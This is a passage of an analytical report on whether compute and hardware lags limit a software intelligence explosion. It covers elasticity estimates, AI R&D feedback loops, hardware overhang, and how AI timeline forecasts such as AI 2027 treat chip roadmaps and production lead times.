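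Economists describe such limits with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)R^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing power and R is research labour by people or AI. α is the weight on computing power, and ρ measures how easily labour can replace it. If ρ is negative, R^ρ shrinks towards zero as R grows, so the pace of progress can't exceed α^(1/ρ) × K, however much research labour is added.

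The table uses a compute share of 0.5, as Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) does, and sets the current pace to 1:

| ρ | With 100 times the research labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0x | 2.0x | 2x |
| −0.4 | 3.9x | 4.9x | 5.7x |
| −0.2 | 6.0x | 10x | 32x |
| 0 | 10x | 32x | No ceiling |

Epoch AI has used the formula to argue against a software intelligence explosion. It cited a study of American manufacturing whose results correspond to a ρ of about −0.4, and concluded that acceleration would fade before software became ten times more efficient. It acknowledged that it knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research itself.

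#### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought paper, thinks estimates of ρ from the wider economy are a poor guide to AI research. Economists typically measure ρ when the ratio of labour to capital changes by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. Their estimates also usually cover a short period. In the long run, businesses find new ways to use abundant labour, and estimates of ρ move closer to zero. AI researchers who think very fast might make similar changes to their work in days or weeks.

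Factory studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. The median guess was six times. A ρ of −0.4 would limit the gain from unlimited superhuman researchers to about six times as well, which Davidson finds implausible.

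His most direct objection is that the real input is experiments, not computing power. If AI algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so K effectively grows too.

A sceptic can object that only experiments nearly as large as the largest training runs are informative, and that fixed hardware limits how many of those can be run. Davidson replies that researchers may learn to extrapolate from smaller experiments. He adds that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's total AI computing power. The world can therefore run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

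That historical argument is weaker than it looks. As hardware grew, researchers could make easy discoveries at each new, unexplored scale, but on fixed hardware they would run out of new scales. Davidson himself gave this reason when he lowered an earlier estimate of research returns.

Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that compute bottlenecks would matter little in the early stages. The table only partly supports the second claim. With 1,000 times the labour, progress would already be three times as fast at a ρ of 0 as at −0.2, though even at −0.2 it would be ten times as fast as now. He estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware.

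#### What spending by AI companies shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily AI companies can replace computing power with researchers. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using much more computing power for each researcher:

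ln(compute per researcher) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant

The elasticity σ equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). Labour can replace computing power without limit if σ is above 1, but only up to a limit if σ is below 1.

They estimated σ at 2.58, which would allow software to advance rapidly without better chips. They then assumed that progress depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, and added the size of each company's training runs to the equation. Near-frontier experiments have become more expensive because models have grown faster than computing has become cheaper. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

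The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always spent a third as much on it as on training. They warn that this assumption could make the estimate for near-frontier experiments badly wrong.

Later evidence casts doubt on the assumption. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't bias the estimate of σ if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

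The more favourable estimate also depends on how the researchers calculate the price of compute, and it falls from 2.58 to 0.89 with an alternative method. Whitfill and Wu call the results of their checks qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 implies complements rather than substitutes. The margin of error does include 1, and even at 0.89 the ceiling would be roughly 300 times the current pace with a compute share of 0.5. Still, the evidence for easy substitution is less solid than the 2.58 estimate suggests.

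#### Better algorithms may need larger training runs

Fixed hardware could also limit the benefit of discoveries after researchers have made them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the gain from some methods grows with the size of the training run. Cunningham and colleagues use two simple formulas to show what this could mean. Let A be the quality of algorithms and T the training compute. Researchers usually assume that

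capability = A × T

In an extreme alternative, better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them:

capability = (the lesser of A and T) × T

Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000 in both versions. Raising A further to 1,000 increases capability to 100,000 in the usual version, but leaves it at 10,000 in the alternative until the company has more chips. AI researchers could make many discoveries that have little effect until new hardware arrives.

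The truth is probably somewhere in between. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because companies kept building larger clusters. If hardware were fixed, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that don't need more compute.

Experiments inside AI companies would provide better evidence than data on past spending. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that the data behind the debate are weaker than most people realise. A company could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive. They suggest that companies could more cheaply ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

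### How strong is the software loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more people or chips. They multiplied three quantities:

loop strength = return to research × extra research effort from better AI × extra capability from better algorithms

Acceleration sustains itself if the return to research (how much algorithms improve as research inputs grow), multiplied by how much those better algorithms increase research effort, is greater than 1. The return to research is estimated at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both grew about threefold a year. Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. Tripling algorithmic efficiency raises that score by about seven points. For acceleration to sustain itself, those seven points must roughly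 triple research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

The actual gain is probably smaller. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, released in 2026, scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. Over roughly that period, Anthropic's staff went from getting little or no measurable benefit from AI to reporting that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives a loop strength just under 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

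The result depends heavily on the rate of software progress. They used three times a year but also cite an estimate of ten. At ten times a year, with research inputs still growing threefold, the required gain would fall from 15% to about 7% a point, so 9% would be enough. At 1.5 times a year, the lowest rate they cite, the required gain would be about 42%. The calculation therefore can't rule out that self-sustaining acceleration has begun, but the staff probably exaggerated, which makes this less likely.

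The loop is also changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools internally had grown 100-fold in six months. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include academics and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. They calculate that progress could become ten times as fast within about 18 months if AI took over all AI research and no other bottleneck appeared. They describe the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed and note that training runs of three months or more could also limit the pace.

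Any acceleration might be temporary. AI helps most with software it can test easily, such as the low-level programs that run on each chip, and those gains end once the chip runs near its peak performance. Other tasks may still need people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore distinguishes AI that does the same research with less computing power from AI that can take over tasks previously requiring humans. More efficient AI can't finish a project faster if the remaining work requires people. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that such friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

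But a small contribution from hardware might make a large difference. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and only 5% of the research in other sectors. Growth becomes explosive within six years. TSMC takes about that long to develop a new process, so hardware under development today could arrive in time to contribute.

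AI can also increase computing power without improving chip technology. Better models bring in revenue, which companies can spend on more of the current chips. Cunningham and colleagues think this economic loop is already operating. How long the loop takes depends on how fast suppliers can deliver.

### Hardware overhang

A software advance can take effect much faster than a chip advance because the hardware to run it already exists. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term as a situation in which there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems when developers finish the software. There would then soon be a great many copies of the first such system. Without an overhang, the first system would be expensive to run, so there would be few copies until hardware became cheaper.

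Existing data centres could provide a large overhang, meaning computing power that better software could put to use. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if such AI needed about as much computing power as today's systems. Leading AI companies employ only thousands. Later software gains would also spread quickly. If engineers halved the computation each AI researcher needs, the same chips could run twice as many, usually after some weeks or months of adapting the software. New chips spread more slowly. Blackwell chips provided only about half of the world's AI computing power after five quarters of rapidly growing sales.

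The overhang supplies labour, though, but not necessarily the other things research needs. A chip that runs an AI researcher can't run an experiment or serve a customer at the same time. If experiments are the bottleneck, a company might gain little from using most of its chips to run AI researchers. The first AI to match top researchers could also cost far more to run than today's models, as in the alternative AI Impacts describes.

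"Overhang" can also mean how much developers could quickly scale up their training runs. *Taboo "compute overhang"* notes that researchers use several definitions and recommends avoiding the term or defining it each time. The training sense matters mainly in debates about pausing AI development. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, explains the worry using the example of a five-year ban on AI progress. Chips would keep improving during the ban, so developers could train much larger models as soon as it ended, and AI might suddenly become much more capable.

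Heninger looked for similar leaps in other technologies and found none. A reader of the AI Impacts blog replied that AI may be different, because most technologies depend on research into the technology itself, whereas AI depends on computing power that gets cheaper with or without a pause.

The size of any leap in AI after a pause depends on how fast hardware improves. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* treats the shortage of AI chips as strong evidence against a sharp jump. A commenter disagreed, suggesting that three new generations of Nvidia chips in three years, each four times as good, would let developers buy 64 times as much computing power for the same money. Recent trends don't support that figure. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance grows 1.49-fold a year, which would amount to only 3.3-fold in three years and 7.3-fold in five.

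Without a ban, training compute growing four to five times a year would rise at least a thousandfold in five years. After a five-year ban, cheaper chips would therefore make up only a small part of that lost growth, unless companies had also kept buying more chips during the ban. They might well do so to run existing models for customers.

In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the overhang argument as a reason to develop AI quickly, according to *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page objects that he undermined this argument by then rushing to build far more computing hardware. If a large stock of chips makes sudden progress dangerous, adding to the stock increases the danger.

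## How do AI forecasts allow for hardware lags, and how well have they done?

Most AI forecasts include no explicit delay for chip development. They extend past trends in computing power, which already include the usual lag because researchers measured them on chips that companies could buy. Leaving out a separate delay has caused little error so far. The most detailed forecast of computing power, from April 2025, has turned out too low because companies bought more chips than its author expected, while new designs arrived about when he expected.

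### What four forecasts assume about hardware

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI comparable to the human brain, and when a developer could afford it. She assumed that computing power per dollar would grow smoothly, doubling about every two and a half years. Her median date for AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution was 2050.

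In 2023, Tom Davidson used the same starting point but let AI gradually take over research on both software and chips. His model included a delay of about a year between chip research and the use of better chips, shorter than the 18 to 36 months the industry needs to bring a chip to market. The model predicted human-level AI in 2040. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that computing power and algorithms have since advanced faster than Davidson expected. With newer data, his model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

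The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI companies automate their own research and build superintelligence by the end of 2027. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, worked out how much computing power they would have. He split yearly growth in the world's stock of AI chips into two rates:

1.35 (performance per unit of silicon area) × 1.65 (silicon area produced) ≈ 2.25

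Dean expected packaging and memory to limit production until the end of 2027. After that, he thought a shortage of wafers would cut production growth from 1.65x to about 1.25x a year. His forecast uses real chip roadmaps but has no general delay for hardware. It also gives AI little influence on hardware. Superintelligence exists by late 2027 in the scenario, but AI raises the average efficiency of chips made that year only from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of an H100. Dean delays hardware invented in the second half of 2027 until 2028 to give factories time to make it.

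The same group's current model, from December 2025, assumes that growth in computing power will slow as companies run into limits on chips, money and energy. In this model, AI speeds up software research but doesn't improve chips or factories. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added a delay for software, so that a better algorithm takes effect only after a training run. The model still has no delay for hardware, and doesn't need one as long as it doesn't let AI speed up hardware.

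| Forecast | Hardware assumption | Explicit delay | Headline date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Price-performance doubles about every 2.5 years | None | 2050 |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI gradually automates chip research | About one year | 2040, or about a decade earlier with newer data |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | 1.35x efficiency and 1.65x production a year | Only through the launch dates of named chips | Superintelligence by the end of 2027 |
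| AI Futures model, 2025–2026 | Growth in computing power slows, and AI doesn't improve hardware | For training runs, but not for chips | Automated coding around 2028 to 2032, depending on the forecaster and edition |

The dates refer to different achievements, so the table doesn't show that forecasters have simply become more optimistic.

### How far a hardware delay moves the date

Suppose price-performance stood still for some years while everything else continued as before. The date at which developers reached a given level of effective compute would then move by

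delay = years of standstill × ln(h) ÷ ln(G)

where h is the usual yearly growth in price-performance and G is the yearly growth in effective compute from all sources. At Cotra's rate, h is 1.32. If training compute grows 4.5x a year and software efficiency 2.8x, G is 12.6. A three-year standstill then delays the date by only 3 × 0.11 = 0.33 years, or about four months. If effective compute grew only 2.5x a year in total, the same standstill would cost 11 months.

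A forecast can leave out chip development and still be roughly right because better chips are only one of several sources of growth, and the others are currently growing faster. The calculation assumes that companies could keep increasing their spending and their use of existing chips during the standstill.

Slower growth in total computing power matters much more, though estimates of its effect differ widely. The AI Futures Project found that assuming slower growth in computing power and research staff than it had in *AI 2027* delayed its forecast for automated coding by about one year.

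Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, get delays of four to seven years. They forecast time horizons, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person needs) that AI can complete with a given reliability. METR, a research group that tests AI models, found that this length doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025. OpenAI's computing power also grew at a steady rate over roughly the same period. The forecast assumes that the number of experiments, and not the amount of research labour, determines how fast algorithms improve. It follows that

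growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of computing power

If computing power grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. The researchers applied this to OpenAI's projection that its computing power will grow at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

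The delays are longest for the hardest milestones, because AI reaches the easier ones before the slowdown starts. A forecast for 2027 would hardly change.

The evidence for the formula is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested part of it on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same algorithms but used different amounts of training compute. The time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, though it showed signs of levelling off at the top. The assumption about experiments matters more, because it rules out the acceleration driven by AI researchers on fixed hardware discussed in the previous section. If that happened, both the delay and the original dates would be wrong.

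### Have the hardware predictions come true?

Cotra's smooth curve has matched the average since the early 2010s but has been wrong in most individual years. A forecaster who applied her rate from early 2023 would have predicted a 1.5-fold gain in price-performance by mid-2024, but Epoch AI estimates that the actual gain was less than 1.1-fold. The switch to Blackwell then lifted price-performance slightly above the curve. Such uneven progress hardly matters for a forecast 30 years ahead but can matter a lot for one that covers two or three years.

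Dean made enough specific predictions to test several of them:

| Dean's prediction | Outcome so far |
|---|---|
| The world's stock of AI computing power grows 2.1x in 2025 | About 3x, by Epoch AI's estimate |
| AI data centres need 15 GW in 2025 | About 30 GW at the start of 2026 |
| The leading company spends $12.5–16 billion on computing in 2025 and $30–40 billion in 2026 | OpenAI spent about $17 billion in 2025 and planned $50 billion for 2026 |
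| Rubin enters mass production in late 2026 | First production shipments between August and October 2026 |
| Wafers are very unlikely to limit AI chip production before 2028 | N3 wafers were already short in late 2026 |
| The leading company runs many of its own inference chips from early 2027 | Not yet due, but most of OpenAI's Jalapeño output will probably come at the end of 2027 |
| The leading company uses about 10 GW by December 2027 | Not yet due, but OpenAI forecasts a "low double-digit" number |

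The 30 GW figure comes from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on Dean's earlier projection and may count some equipment that he left out. The figures for OpenAI come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, which cites OpenAI's internal forecast and testimony by its president, Greg Brockman.

Dean's forecast was too low mainly because the industry made more chips than he expected. Blackwell does about 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations per second as the H100 on about twice the silicon, a gain of about 15% per unit of area, while Dean had assumed 22% for the average chip of 2025. Computing power sold grew about 3.1-fold in 2025. Even if efficiency rose by the full 1.35x he assumed, silicon area must have grown about 2.3-fold, well above the 1.65-fold growth he expected.

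Those extra chips may also explain why wafers ran short earlier than he predicted. He had expected AI chips to use at most 40% of TSMC's capacity on its N5 and N3 processes by 2027.

Faster growth in hardware hasn't made the rest of the *AI 2027* scenario come true sooner. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI progress was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures it included. A global shortage of chips therefore doesn't explain the delay. The leading company didn't obviously lack computing power either. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, or about 2.5 million H100-equivalents at Dean's figure of 750 watts each. That falls between the averages he gave the leading company for 2025 (1 million) and 2026 (4 million). The AI Futures Project attributes part of the gap to having overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research when the scenario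 began.

Some older predictions won't be testable for years. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* projected that chip production could support a single training run of 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 operations by 2030. The upper figure is 50 times the lower one, so the projection will probably turn out right but be of little use to forecasters.

### Will computing power grow more slowly as projects get bigger?

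In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that scale itself would slow growth. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in computing power would earn, so investors prefer to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see what the resulting AI can sell, and then decide again. Each round takes longer than the last because larger orders require slower kinds of construction:

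| Investment in computing power | What the company has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Have a chip factory upgraded | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Have a new leading-edge factory built | 4–5 years |

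Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing power at the time, and that total was growing 2.2x a year. At that rate, it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. Epoch AI moved that date to 2035 to allow for longer lead times.

A company growing 2.2x a year takes 2.9 years to grow tenfold. If the next tenfold step takes a year longer, growth falls to 1.8x a year. The size of the effect is uncertain, and Epoch AI said it might be only half as large. The essay also describes ways to shorten lead times. For example, xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years, and companies can apply for permits before they have the money.

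The philosopher Toby Ord expects an appreciable slowdown from 2027 for a different reason. AI companies have recently gained a lot from reinforcement learning, which was easy to expand while it used little of their computing power. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total training budget by only 9% if it starts at 1% of that budget, but makes the total 5.5 times as large if it starts at half. Companies then need new data centres for gains they used to get by reassigning chips. Kokotajlo made a similar point in December 2025 and thought progress would fall back towards its long-run rate.

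Training runs can't keep getting longer either. Epoch AI estimates that their length has grown 1.4x a year since 2020 and will reach nine months, about the longest worthwhile length, by around 2027.

#### Growth since the argument appeared

Spending by the leading companies has sped up since Epoch AI's essay. OpenAI planned to triple its spending on computing in 2026, compared with the 2.2x growth in the essay. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 GW of power capacity by the end of that year. Since newer chips do more per watt, that implies roughly a fourfold increase in computing power in one year. If OpenAI then reaches 12 GW at the end of 2027, its power capacity will have grown 2.5x a year, slightly below the 3x a year of 2023 to 2025.

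Earlier predictions of a slowdown also came too soon. In 2022, CSET expected growth in computing power to slow and concluded that progress towards more powerful AI would have to depend less on increasing it. Instead, companies spent far more on computing power. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that current growth in computing power, investment and energy use can continue until 2030, and that a change in investor sentiment is one of the most likely reasons it might not.

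But part of the leading companies' growth comes from taking a larger share of the world's chips. Sales of new computing power are growing only about 2.5x a year, so a company whose computing power grows 4x a year has to keep increasing its share. Dean expected the leader's share to rise from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% three years later. From there, it could grow at most fivefold, to 100%.

The hardest part of the lead-time argument is also untested. OpenAI's $50 billion for 2026 is on the scale of very large data centres and factory upgrades, while the four- to five-year lead times apply to investments of around $300 billion, which require new factories. TSMC and the memory makers have started building some of these, but several won't reach volume production until 2028. If computing power is still growing at close to its current rate in 2029, the argument will look wrong. Continued growth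 in 2027 would be much weaker evidence against it, because most of that year's chips will come from factories that already exist.

Growth could remain rapid even with a slowdown. Europe 2031 allows for one and projects that global AI capacity will rise from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to 370 GW by 2031, which is 1.65x a year over five years. If chips also became 1.4x more energy-efficient each year, computing power would grow about 2.3x a year.

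### Which chips could be ready by the forecast dates?

Many current forecasts concern the automation of AI companies' own work. The AI Futures Project defines an "automated coder" as AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, while his colleague Eli Lifland's median was mid-2030. The group said in August that its timelines had shortened slightly. It also calculated that automated coding would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the pace of *AI 2027*, or in early 2028 at 60%. All its dates now assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, a more demanding goal, by March 2028.

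The table sets these dates beside the chip roadmaps, allowing a few months to a year between first shipments and high volume.

| Date | Forecast or target | Newest chips probably in high volume | State of those chips in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | Automated coder at 75% of the *AI 2027* pace | Rubin | Shipping |
| March 2028 | OpenAI's automated AI researcher | Rubin and Jalapeño | Rubin shipping, Jalapeño manufactured and in testing |
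| Mid-2028 | Kokotajlo's April median | Rubin Ultra, if it isn't late | Nvidia reportedly testing memory options |
| Mid-2030 | Lifland's April median | Feynman, and perhaps its successor | Feynman's main features probably fixed, its successor's probably still open |

The entries for Feynman use the earlier estimate that architects fix a chip's main features about 30 months before it goes on sale. A launch in the second half of 2028 would place that step in the first half of 2026.

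Shorter forecasts depend more on chips that companies are already making or have already designed. If capacity keeps growing 2.5x a year, chips sold after the end of 2026 will provide about 75% of the total by mid-2028 and 96% by mid-2030. But nearly all the chips in use in mid-2028 will have designs that exist today, so neither a new idea for a chip nor the failure of a project that starts next year can do much to change when a mid-2028 milestone is reached.

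Supply is therefore a bigger threat to a 2028 forecast than a late chip. Memory makers may not deliver enough HBM4, and data centres may not have enough power. By the formula above, a one-year standstill in price-performance, which has recently grown 1.49x a year, would delay the forecast date by about two months. For a 2030 forecast, new chip designs and new factories both matter more, as does the chance that investors lose patience.

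Hardware lags become more important once AI has automated coding. If Kokotajlo's median is right, an automated coder will be finished in mid-2028. Rubin will need at least 15 to 20 months from tape-out to high volume if current reports are right, and Jalapeño about 26. With similar lags, even if the automated coder completed a better chip design on its first day, the new chip would become common only between late 2029 and the second half of 2030.

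The AI Futures forecasters adjust for this by judgement, because their model doesn't cover it. In December 2025, Lifland raised the probability that superintelligence would follow automated coding within three years from the model's 43% to 60%, partly because AI might also speed up chip research and production. Three years is long enough for a new design to reach data centres in quantity. He also raised the one-year probability from 26% to 30%, and wrote that a year "might be enough" for automated hardware work to make a substantial difference. That fits the chip industry's record less well. Within a year, AI could perhaps help factories produce more of the current chips, but a design it started after automating coding would probably still be in the factory or the test laboratory.

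Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, made a larger adjustment in August. In each simulated future, he limited the time between automated coding and AI that matches top experts at virtually every mental task to two, five or ten years, or left it unlimited, with each of the four options equally likely. He thinks including hardware automation would make a gap of more than five years quite unlikely. Five years is enough to complete a chip project and ramp up production, and is about the minimum that TSMC's chief executive gives for a new manufacturing process.
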